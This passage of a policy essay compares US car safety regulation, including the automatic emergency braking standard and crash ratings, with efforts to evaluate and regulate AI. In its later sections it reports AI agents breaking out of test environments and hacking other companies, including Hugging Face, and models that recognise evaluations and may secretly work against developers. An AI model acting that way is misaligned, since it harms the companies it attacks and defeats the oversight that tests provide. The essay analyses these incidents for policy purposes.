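|---|---|---|
| Equipment | AEB and forward collision warning | AEB, pedestrian AEB and forward collision warning |
| Vehicle ahead | Automatic braking at low speed | No contact in tests at up to 62 mph, and automatic braking at up to 90 mph |
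| Pedestrians | No promise | No contact in tests by day and in the dark, and automatic braking at up to 45 mph |
| Share of vehicles | Nearly all | All |
| Date for most vehicles | Production year from September 2022 | September 2029 |
| Date for vehicles of 8,501–10,000 lb | 2026 | September 2029 |
| Consequence of failure | Bad publicity | The manufacturer may not sell the vehicle |

Speed makes the biggest difference to the engineering. The distance a car needs to stop rises with the square of its speed:

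Stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

If the brakes slow the car at 0.8 g, it needs about 26 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 160 feet from 62 mph. To avoid a stationary vehicle, the system therefore has to start braking about 0.7 seconds before the collision would occur at 25 mph, but about 1.8 seconds before it at 62 mph. A driver who hasn't reacted with 0.7 seconds left has almost certainly missed the danger, but one with 1.8 seconds left may be about to change lanes. If the system waits to see whether the driver does, it will hit the vehicle ahead, so it has to brake early and will sometimes do so unnecessarily. For this reason the standard also tests for false activation, in which a car brakes when there is nothing to hit.

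NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It estimated the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion. Assuming annual sales of 17 million vehicles, as NHTSA did in its stability control rule, the cost is about $21 per vehicle, compared with $58 for that rule. The difference makes sense if most cars already have the sensors and only need better performance from them, but manufacturers dispute that this would be enough.

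Most stability control systems already met the standard when NHTSA issued it, but many AEB systems fall short of FMVSS 127. The share of vehicles with AEB therefore gives little idea of how much the mandate would add, which depends on how many vehicles would have passed the new tests without it.

### The petitions and the lawsuit

In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association representing General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and most other large manufacturers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. Toyota and Volkswagen also filed their own petitions, as did Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus, a small sports car maker. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency's reply that November, granted parts of the petitions and clarified some requirements but left the standard largely unchanged. John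 Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, called the reply "a disastrous decision" and said the standard would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without doing much for safety.

The Alliance sued on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025) quotes the Alliance's claim that the standard is "practically impossible with available technology". That claim matters legally because the 1966 Act allows only "practicable" standards. Consumer Reports disagrees, saying NHTSA had already shown that manufacturers could meet the standard with current technology. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a few good systems can show that a test is passable, while a manufacturer has to certify every model it sells, including those with the cheapest sensors.

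According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the new administration told agencies on January 20 to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. In February the Department of Transportation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the case while the department reviewed the standard. The Alliance did not object, the court agreed four days later, and the case has been on hold since.

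In January 2025, NHTSA issued a notice that delayed only the amendments of the previous November, though some reports at the time gave the impression that the administration had put the standard itself on hold. The 2029 deadline stayed in force, so manufacturers had to keep designing for a standard that the government might change.

Experience with heavy trucks, for which the 2021 law also ordered an AEB rule, gives some support to the argument about false braking. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road, in some cases coming to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Truckers also reported that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends had set off the brakes, and one driver's truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway. NHTSA and the agency that regulates trucking companies proposed a truck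 standard in 2023, met strong opposition and decided to write a revised proposal.

This evidence is limited because eighteen complaints do not establish how often the fault occurs, and an 80,000-pound truck handles very differently from a car, as the drivers' association itself argues. It still shows why NHTSA needs to measure unwanted braking as well as missed obstacles. Frequent false braking can cause crashes and may lead drivers to switch the system off, much as unpopular interlocks turned the public against seat belt rules in 1974.

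### New tests for NCAP

NHTSA updated its rating programme, NCAP, in 2024, the same year it issued the standard. The update tightened the existing criteria for AEB and added four technologies: pedestrian AEB, lane-keeping assist, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention, which acts to keep the car from moving into an occupied lane. The changes were due to apply from the 2026 model year.

In April 2025 a group representing nearly all major manufacturers complained that NHTSA had not published the procedures for a separate test in the update, which measures how badly the front of a vehicle injures a pedestrian it hits. In September, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, the agency postponed the update to the 2027 model year. The complaint was reasonable, since engineers cannot design for an unpublished test, but it concerned only the pedestrian injury test, and the delay also held back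 the new AEB criteria. Buyers of 2026 models therefore had no official NCAP result for pedestrian AEB, and manufacturers had one less reason to improve these systems before the law required them to.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports early results from the update, listing 102 models from ten manufacturers that met the new pedestrian protection criteria in the 2027 model year. These results concern the design of the vehicle's front end and do not show whether the car would have braked in time.

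### The proposal to wait until 2031

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for FMVSS 127 from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles would have until September 2032. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary NCAP tests in which the systems in 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

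Frontal crash ratings had shown that cars could pass a 35 mph test long before the law required them to. With automatic emergency braking, the agency used rating tests as evidence that manufacturers were not ready for a standard it had already issued.

The tests are relevant because they cover the same weaknesses that Consumer Reports had described, but they are weaker evidence that manufacturers need until 2031. The announcement gives no pass rates, and the cars went on sale more than four years before the original deadline. Manufacturers would have designed most of them before the final rule appeared in May 2024. Poor results from 2025 models show how much work remained without showing how much of it manufacturers could finish by 2029.

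NHTSA worries that some vehicles may not be able to comply in time if it keeps the date, according to Land Line's report on the notice. Manufacturers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale, and they cannot legally sell one they cannot certify. Bozzella welcomed the proposal but also wanted substantial changes to the standard, warning that some models might otherwise disappear from the market. NHTSA had a similar worry when it rejected a rollover standard in 1994.

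A phase-in like the one for stability control would also address this risk, because manufacturers could start with their best systems and leave the hardest models until last. FMVSS 127 instead sets one date for nearly every vehicle, and the proposal moves that date without adding intermediate targets.

NHTSA's view of the technology has changed considerably. When the agency issued the standard in 2024, under the Biden administration, its deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, said that AEB was "mature enough to require", and NHTSA expected many vehicles to comply ahead of the deadline. In 2026, under the Trump administration, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Politics may explain part of the change, but the Supreme Court's 1983 air bag decision requires NHTSA to give adequate reasons for it. The NCAP results are the main technical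 evidence in the announcement, so their quality will matter if the delay becomes final and someone challenges it.

Safety groups objected the same day. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, called the delay unnecessary because manufacturers had already been given more than five years to comply and about 90 per cent of new cars had some form of AEB. She also found it odd that the department was speeding up approval of self-driving vehicles, which rely on automatic braking, while giving manufacturers more time to make the same technology work in ordinary cars.

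The 90 per cent figure gives her argument little support, since a car with low-speed AEB may be far from passing at 62 mph. Her comparison with self-driving vehicles is harder for the department to answer, although those vehicles often carry more sensors than the price of an ordinary car allows.

If the standard would save 360 lives a year once all vehicles on the road met it, as NHTSA estimates, a two-year delay would eventually lead to roughly 720 additional deaths (2 × 360), spread over the many years that the affected vehicles stay in use. The true number would be lower if manufacturers improved their systems before the law required it, or if the first systems built to the standard caused crashes by braking unnecessarily, which is one of the risks on which NHTSA has asked for data.

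The proposal also covers tolerances for test speeds and how to check that a car detects a fault in its AEB system and warns the driver. NHTSA is asking for comments on whether the standard is practicable, so the final rule could change more than the date. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wants the agency to keep the performance requirements unchanged.

The delay to 2031 is still a proposal, and the legal deadline for most manufacturers remains September 1, 2029 unless NHTSA issues a final rule changing it. Before that, the public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment. Several reports have described the delay as final. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line both wrote that manufacturers now have until 2031, and the headline of NHTSA's own announcement uses the word "Extends". Boursorama's *Les États-Unis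 proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, correctly calls it a proposal.

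## The crash-test comparison in the debate on AI evaluation

Campaigners, researchers and a law professor have cited car crash tests as a model for evaluating artificial intelligence (AI), but they draw different lessons. Some expect published results to improve AI products without a new law. Others expect the results to provide the basis for a law, and others think that cars became safer because the law came first.

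### Who uses the comparison, and for what

Kevin Frazier, the law professor who has written about IIHS's bumper tests, makes the most direct claim about mandates. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (2023), he argues that IIHS used tests and market pressure to get manufacturers to adopt safety features "that then became the basis for federal regulation". He wants a similar body for AI that would measure what models can do, follow their effects on society and share its findings with regulators and the public. At present, developers hold most of the information a regulator would need. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, for example, it gave no useful details of the model's architecture, hardware or training data. Frazier fears that rules written without this information could protect established companies or drive developers abroad.

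The consortium would need expertise and financial independence like IIHS's, and both are hard to copy. AI companies pay high salaries to the people who would make the best testers. Frazier suggests that the consortium's money could come from AI insurers, if a market for AI insurance develops, from a trust funded by the largest developers, or through the Federal Reserve, which would spare it the annual budget process in Congress.

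His history is partly right. He begins with academic reports on crash injuries, which led manufacturers to fit safer door latches without a mandate. The first federal standard on latches built on existing practice, through the government's purchase specifications. But those reports studied injuries in real crashes, and nobody was yet rating individual models. The 1971 bumper standard, which followed IIHS's tests, fits his claim better. The offset test fits it poorly, because NHTSA withdrew its plan for a standard after nearly every manufacturer had designed for the test.

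A newer project relies on publicity alone. In May 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews media for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute "modeled on independent crash-test ratings". It tests AI products that children use and publishes the results for parents. In *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*, Duffy (2026) reports for CNN that the institute has a $20 million annual budget and that its founder hopes for a "race to the top" among AI companies. She dates independent crash testing to the mid-1990s, when IIHS began its offset ratings. This omits NHTSA's ratings, which started in 1979, and almost 30 years of federal standards. She also warns that ranking the safety of AI tools will probably be "far trickier" than judging a crash, because people use the tools for so many purposes.

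Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how researchers pose as teenagers, where possible on accounts with the product's protections for young users switched on. They often send the same message several times because the answers vary. They judge each harm they find by how likely it is and how bad it would be. A severe harm, such as helping with self-harm, makes a product "unacceptable" even if it is infrequent, and good results elsewhere cannot offset it. Some harms have a numerical threshold. For example, a product must currently recognise at least 95 per cent of clear statements that a young person is in crisis.

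Insurers fund IIHS and gain from strict tests, whereas the institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which have an interest in good ratings. Common Sense Media says it alone controls the standards and the published results, and it bars current employees of funders from the advisory board. It had already published assessments that found risks to teenagers in both companies' chatbots. These safeguards are reasonable, but the institute still depends on money that a company could decline to renew after a bad rating.

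Some AI researchers, including staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and universities, draw a different lesson from the same history in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). They credit Nader and other campaigners with the 1966 Act, and report Nader's view that cars became safer largely because the government enforced its standards. In this version, a public institution with legal powers came first and good measurement followed.

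They are mainly concerned with what the tests measure. Car safety policy focused first on drivers' errors, then on how well a car protects its occupants, and later, in Europe, also on the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. They think AI evaluation still relies too much on fixed sets of questions that show little about real use. By December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10 per cent considered the wider setting.

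### Voluntary evaluation in December 2026

The American government needs developers' consent to test AI models before their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does the testing. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and assessing capabilities that could threaten national security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with it. CAISI can test publicly available models without an agreement, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

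In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by October CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the center's senior officials were to move to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

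In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack computer systems. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The framework was still secret a month later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). NHTSA's early ratings had influence because anyone could read them. Secrecy may be sensible for a test that reveals how to attack a computer network, but customers can't use an unpublished framework to compare models, and competitors don't know what standard to meet.

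In October CAISI and two other federal agencies also issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists steps such as limiting an agent's access to networks, detecting when it has gone beyond its task, and having outside evaluators check the controls. Developers can choose whether to report incidents to CAISI.

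Britain's AI Security Institute likewise depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release, but it has published more of its work. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart released the results of joint tests of an Anthropic model. The British institute also offers Inspect, a software platform that other testers can use.

The broadest promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the six signatories. The companies promised to monitor their most advanced models during training and use, commission outside assessments, and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". Microsoft's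 chief executive attended the White House lunch that day, but Microsoft is not among the signatories.

The companies agreed to deadlines two months later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

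This resembles the 2016 commitment on automatic emergency braking, though the AI companies have months to comply, while the car manufacturers had years. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, just as NHTSA could count the cars with automatic braking, but neither check shows how well the audits or the braking systems work.

OpenAI has gone further than hiring an auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems, in some cases including source code, training data and discussions with its engineers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will look at whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI linked the plan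 to its promises under the accord. Transluce is also a partner of the Youth AI Safety Institute, so the same small group of specialists is working on both public ratings and private assessments.

### What the bills would make compulsory

Two of the bills before Congress would give CAISI a firmer legal basis while keeping evaluation voluntary. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in February, would write the centre into law. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices", and it would assess AI systems using public information or information that developers chose to provide.

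The House version, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is more specific. It appears in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22. Developers could agree to classified or unclassified tests for national security risks, and the centre's director could decide whether to publish the evaluations. The centre would have no power to regulate. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, the same as the starting budget of Common Sense Media's institute for children.

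One clause of the House bill bears directly on the claim that evaluation leads to mandates, because it would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating the activity in question using information that a developer gave the centre. It is not entirely clear whether this would cover the centre's own findings on a model that a developer had supplied. The clause has a sensible purpose, since companies will reveal more if nobody can use the information against them, but it would limit how test results could inform a rule. NHTSA worked under no such restriction, and a poor crash rating typically led it to check whether the car was legal.

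The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require outside evaluation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful actions by an AI system without meaningful human oversight. Licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

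Cybersecurity Dive reports that the auditors would also judge whether the developer's plan was adequate, and would report to CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* puts CAISI's proposed funding at $100 million a year. For three years, the draft would override state laws on how companies develop AI models. Both this override and the audit duties would then lapse unless Congress renewed them.

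Such a law would work differently from a vehicle safety standard. FMVSS 208 sets the same limit on head injury for every car, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet it. The draft would instead have each developer write its own plan and pay an auditor to examine it.

The sponsors later divided the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in July the House Science Committee approved the parts assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The compulsory audits went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law.

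Other proposals range from incident reports to a licence for every AI company:

| Proposal | Outside evaluation | What could happen to a developer | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Voluntary | Nothing | Introduced in February 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Voluntary | Nothing | Substitute text in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Compulsory, by independent organisations | Fines, in the June draft it came from | Introduced in July 2026, now under revision |
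| SAFE AI Act | An outside check of developers' work | Civil penalties, or an emergency order to stop a dangerous model | Outline in November 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Compulsory, by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge could halt a model | Private draft in November 2026 |
| National AI Charter Act | Federal testing of high-risk systems | No release without approval | Framework in October 2026 |
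| Pause bills (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Federal review | A halt above a set amount of training computation, and up to 20 years in prison for violations | In committee |

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act as "targeted". Under the SAFE AI Act, states could adopt stronger rules, whereas the 1966 Act barred them from keeping different vehicle standards.

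Anthropic's draft would put tighter limits on the government's power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could do so only if the Commerce Department asked a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. At the other extreme, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which companies worth $1 billion or more would need permission from Congress to operate. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) reports that the bills to pause large-scale training have gained attention since the election.

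Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in mandatory rules for the most advanced models, but predicts that having a Democratic Congress and a Republican president will make the outcome uncertain.

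Recent accidents have done more than published test scores to create this interest. When Jacobs presented her outline, she said companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer also cited recent incidents. The vehicle safety laws of 1966, 1998 and 2000 also followed deaths and scandals. Evaluations can still matter then, because they give lawmakers some idea of what a company could reasonably do.

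### Legal power and access to the product

NHTSA already had the power to set binding standards when it published its first crash ratings. CAISI has no comparable power. Congress has also never formally authorised it, so a future president could close it or give it other work without needing Congress to repeal a law.

A defender of the comparison could answer that IIHS has never had legal power either, yet manufacturers redesigned the front corners of dozens of models to pass its small-overlap test. This is good evidence that IIHS influenced products, but weaker evidence that it influenced mandates, which it could recommend but only Congress or NHTSA could impose.

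California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for the most advanced AI models, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state called a loss of control of the company's systems. A voluntary test might therefore influence a state rule or a court case even if the federal government does nothing. But the House bill's limit on using developers' information would also apply to states.

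Crash testers also benefit from being able to buy what they test. IIHS buys its cars from dealers, so manufacturers cannot prevent it from testing a model. AI testers can do the same with chatbots on public sale. Common Sense Media asks companies for information but finishes its assessment whether or not they reply.

This does not work for a model that is still inside the company. A prototype car in a design studio endangers almost nobody, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. An outsider who wants to study that danger needs access to the developer's models, records and staff. OpenAI has offered that access to four organisations it chose, and it can decide whom to invite next time. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would partly address this by giving auditors a legal right to company records, personnel and systems, although the developer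 would still hire the auditors.

### Measuring a product that changes

A crash tester knows what a car is for, how fast it is going and which parts of the body can break. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers design generative AI for an open-ended range of uses, so it is hard to say what a test should measure. The same request can also produce different answers, and some harms may develop only over months of conversation.

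The difficulty is also legal, as NHTSA found when a court rejected its test dummy as not objective enough. Common Sense Media says its ratings reflect the judgment of researchers and advisers, not a formula. Such ratings can inform parents, but a regulator bound by the 1966 Act could not turn them directly into a standard. The 95 per cent threshold for recognising a crisis comes closer to an objective standard, provided that everyone uses the same messages and agrees on what counts as recognition.

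AI is easier than a car to test repeatedly. Each crash test destroys a vehicle, so NHTSA seldom repeated one, but a tester can send a chatbot hundreds of messages. If a chatbot recognised only 95 per cent of crisis messages, it would pass 59 independent trials in a row slightly less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). So 59 successes in a row would be fairly strong evidence that it meets the 95 per cent threshold, at least for messages like those in the test.

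Large evaluations still cost money. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, even though Anthropic and Microsoft provided theirs free. The open models needed 20,000 hours on specialised chips. That is modest for a government but a lot for a university group that wants to repeat the work every few months.

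An AI evaluator would have to repeat its tests often because developers keep changing their products. A 2005 car with a good side rating kept the same doors for as long as someone drove it, but a company can alter a chatbot overnight, so last month's rating may describe a version that nobody can use any more. The best response is to test again after every important change. This is possible with software, though crash laboratories could never afford it. Audits every six months, as in the June draft, would miss many changes unless the auditors also followed the company's work between visits.

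### No equivalent of the national crash records

Federal records of road deaths let Kahane and others check whether crash ratings predicted deaths on the road. Nobody keeps comparable national records of harm from AI, so researchers can't check in the same way whether a good score on a safety test predicts safer use.

Such records must include both how often harm occurred and how much people used the product. Usage is easily left out, as the data on driverless cars show. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* describes IIHS's attempt to compare these cars with human drivers. Federal rules have required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not how far their vehicles travel. Only Waymo published its mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate for no other company.

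IIHS found that Waymo's vehicles were in 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The driverless vehicles had 64 crashes of the kind that people report to the police in about 50 million miles, and would have had about 200 at the human rate (64/0.32). Chance could easily move the count of 64 by 16 or so either way, but not to 200. The small number of driverless crashes, compared with more than 24 million human ones, therefore matters less than Jalopnik suggests when it doubts that the comparison means much. A better reason for caution is that IIHS had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported.

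NHTSA had planned a voluntary programme that might have produced more information of this kind. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, under which companies running automated vehicles could apply to take part, submit to independent assessments of their safety practices and report regularly to the agency. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026. The programme never began, even though NHTSA already had legal authority over vehicles and half a century of experience in testing them.

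Several of the AI bills would require developers to report serious safety incidents, which would supply the first of the two numbers. Companies already know how much people use their products, so the second would be easy to collect if the law required it. Tests for the rarest dangers still could not be checked this way, because a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no records. Regulators would have to rely on near misses such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

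### Who gains from a good rating

Someone who buys a car with a good crash rating protects themselves and their family, so they have a reason to read the rating and perhaps to pay more. Ratings for children's AI products work similarly, since a parent can choose the chatbot that is less likely to harm a child.

The harm that most of the bills address would fall on people other than the buyer. A company that buys an AI model to write software gains little if the same model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. It may even prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Frazier acknowledges the related problem that crashes are visible and familiar, while the worst dangers of AI may build up over years and confuse even experts.

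The history of cars suggests that ratings are slow to address harm to others. NHTSA spent more than 40 years rating how well cars protect their occupants before it published results on how badly they injure pedestrians. When it studied vehicles that had improved in the IIHS offset test, it worried that some had become more dangerous to the cars they hit.

Insurance might narrow the gap. Motor insurers pay for injuries to people outside the car as well as inside it, so they have an interest in protecting both. If AI developers had to insure themselves against harm to the public, their insurers would have a similar reason to pay for strict tests. Courts or legislators would first have to make developers liable for such harm, so this remedy also depends on law. Reputation may also help, since a large customer might avoid a developer whose systems have attacked other companies.

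### Designing for the test

Manufacturers strengthened the driver's side of some cars because IIHS tested only that side. AI developers can similarly target a published set of questions. Common Sense Media warns that a company can raise its benchmark score without removing the harm the benchmark is meant to measure, so its researchers also write their own tests for each product.

An AI model might also recognise a test while it is under way. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell test conversations from ordinary use. A car's body cannot recognise a test, although its software can, as the 1998 settlement over diesel emissions showed.

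Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and realistic conversations. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of what it does in normal use. Only the developer has most of those records, so this check again depends on the developer's cooperation or on a law requiring it to share them.
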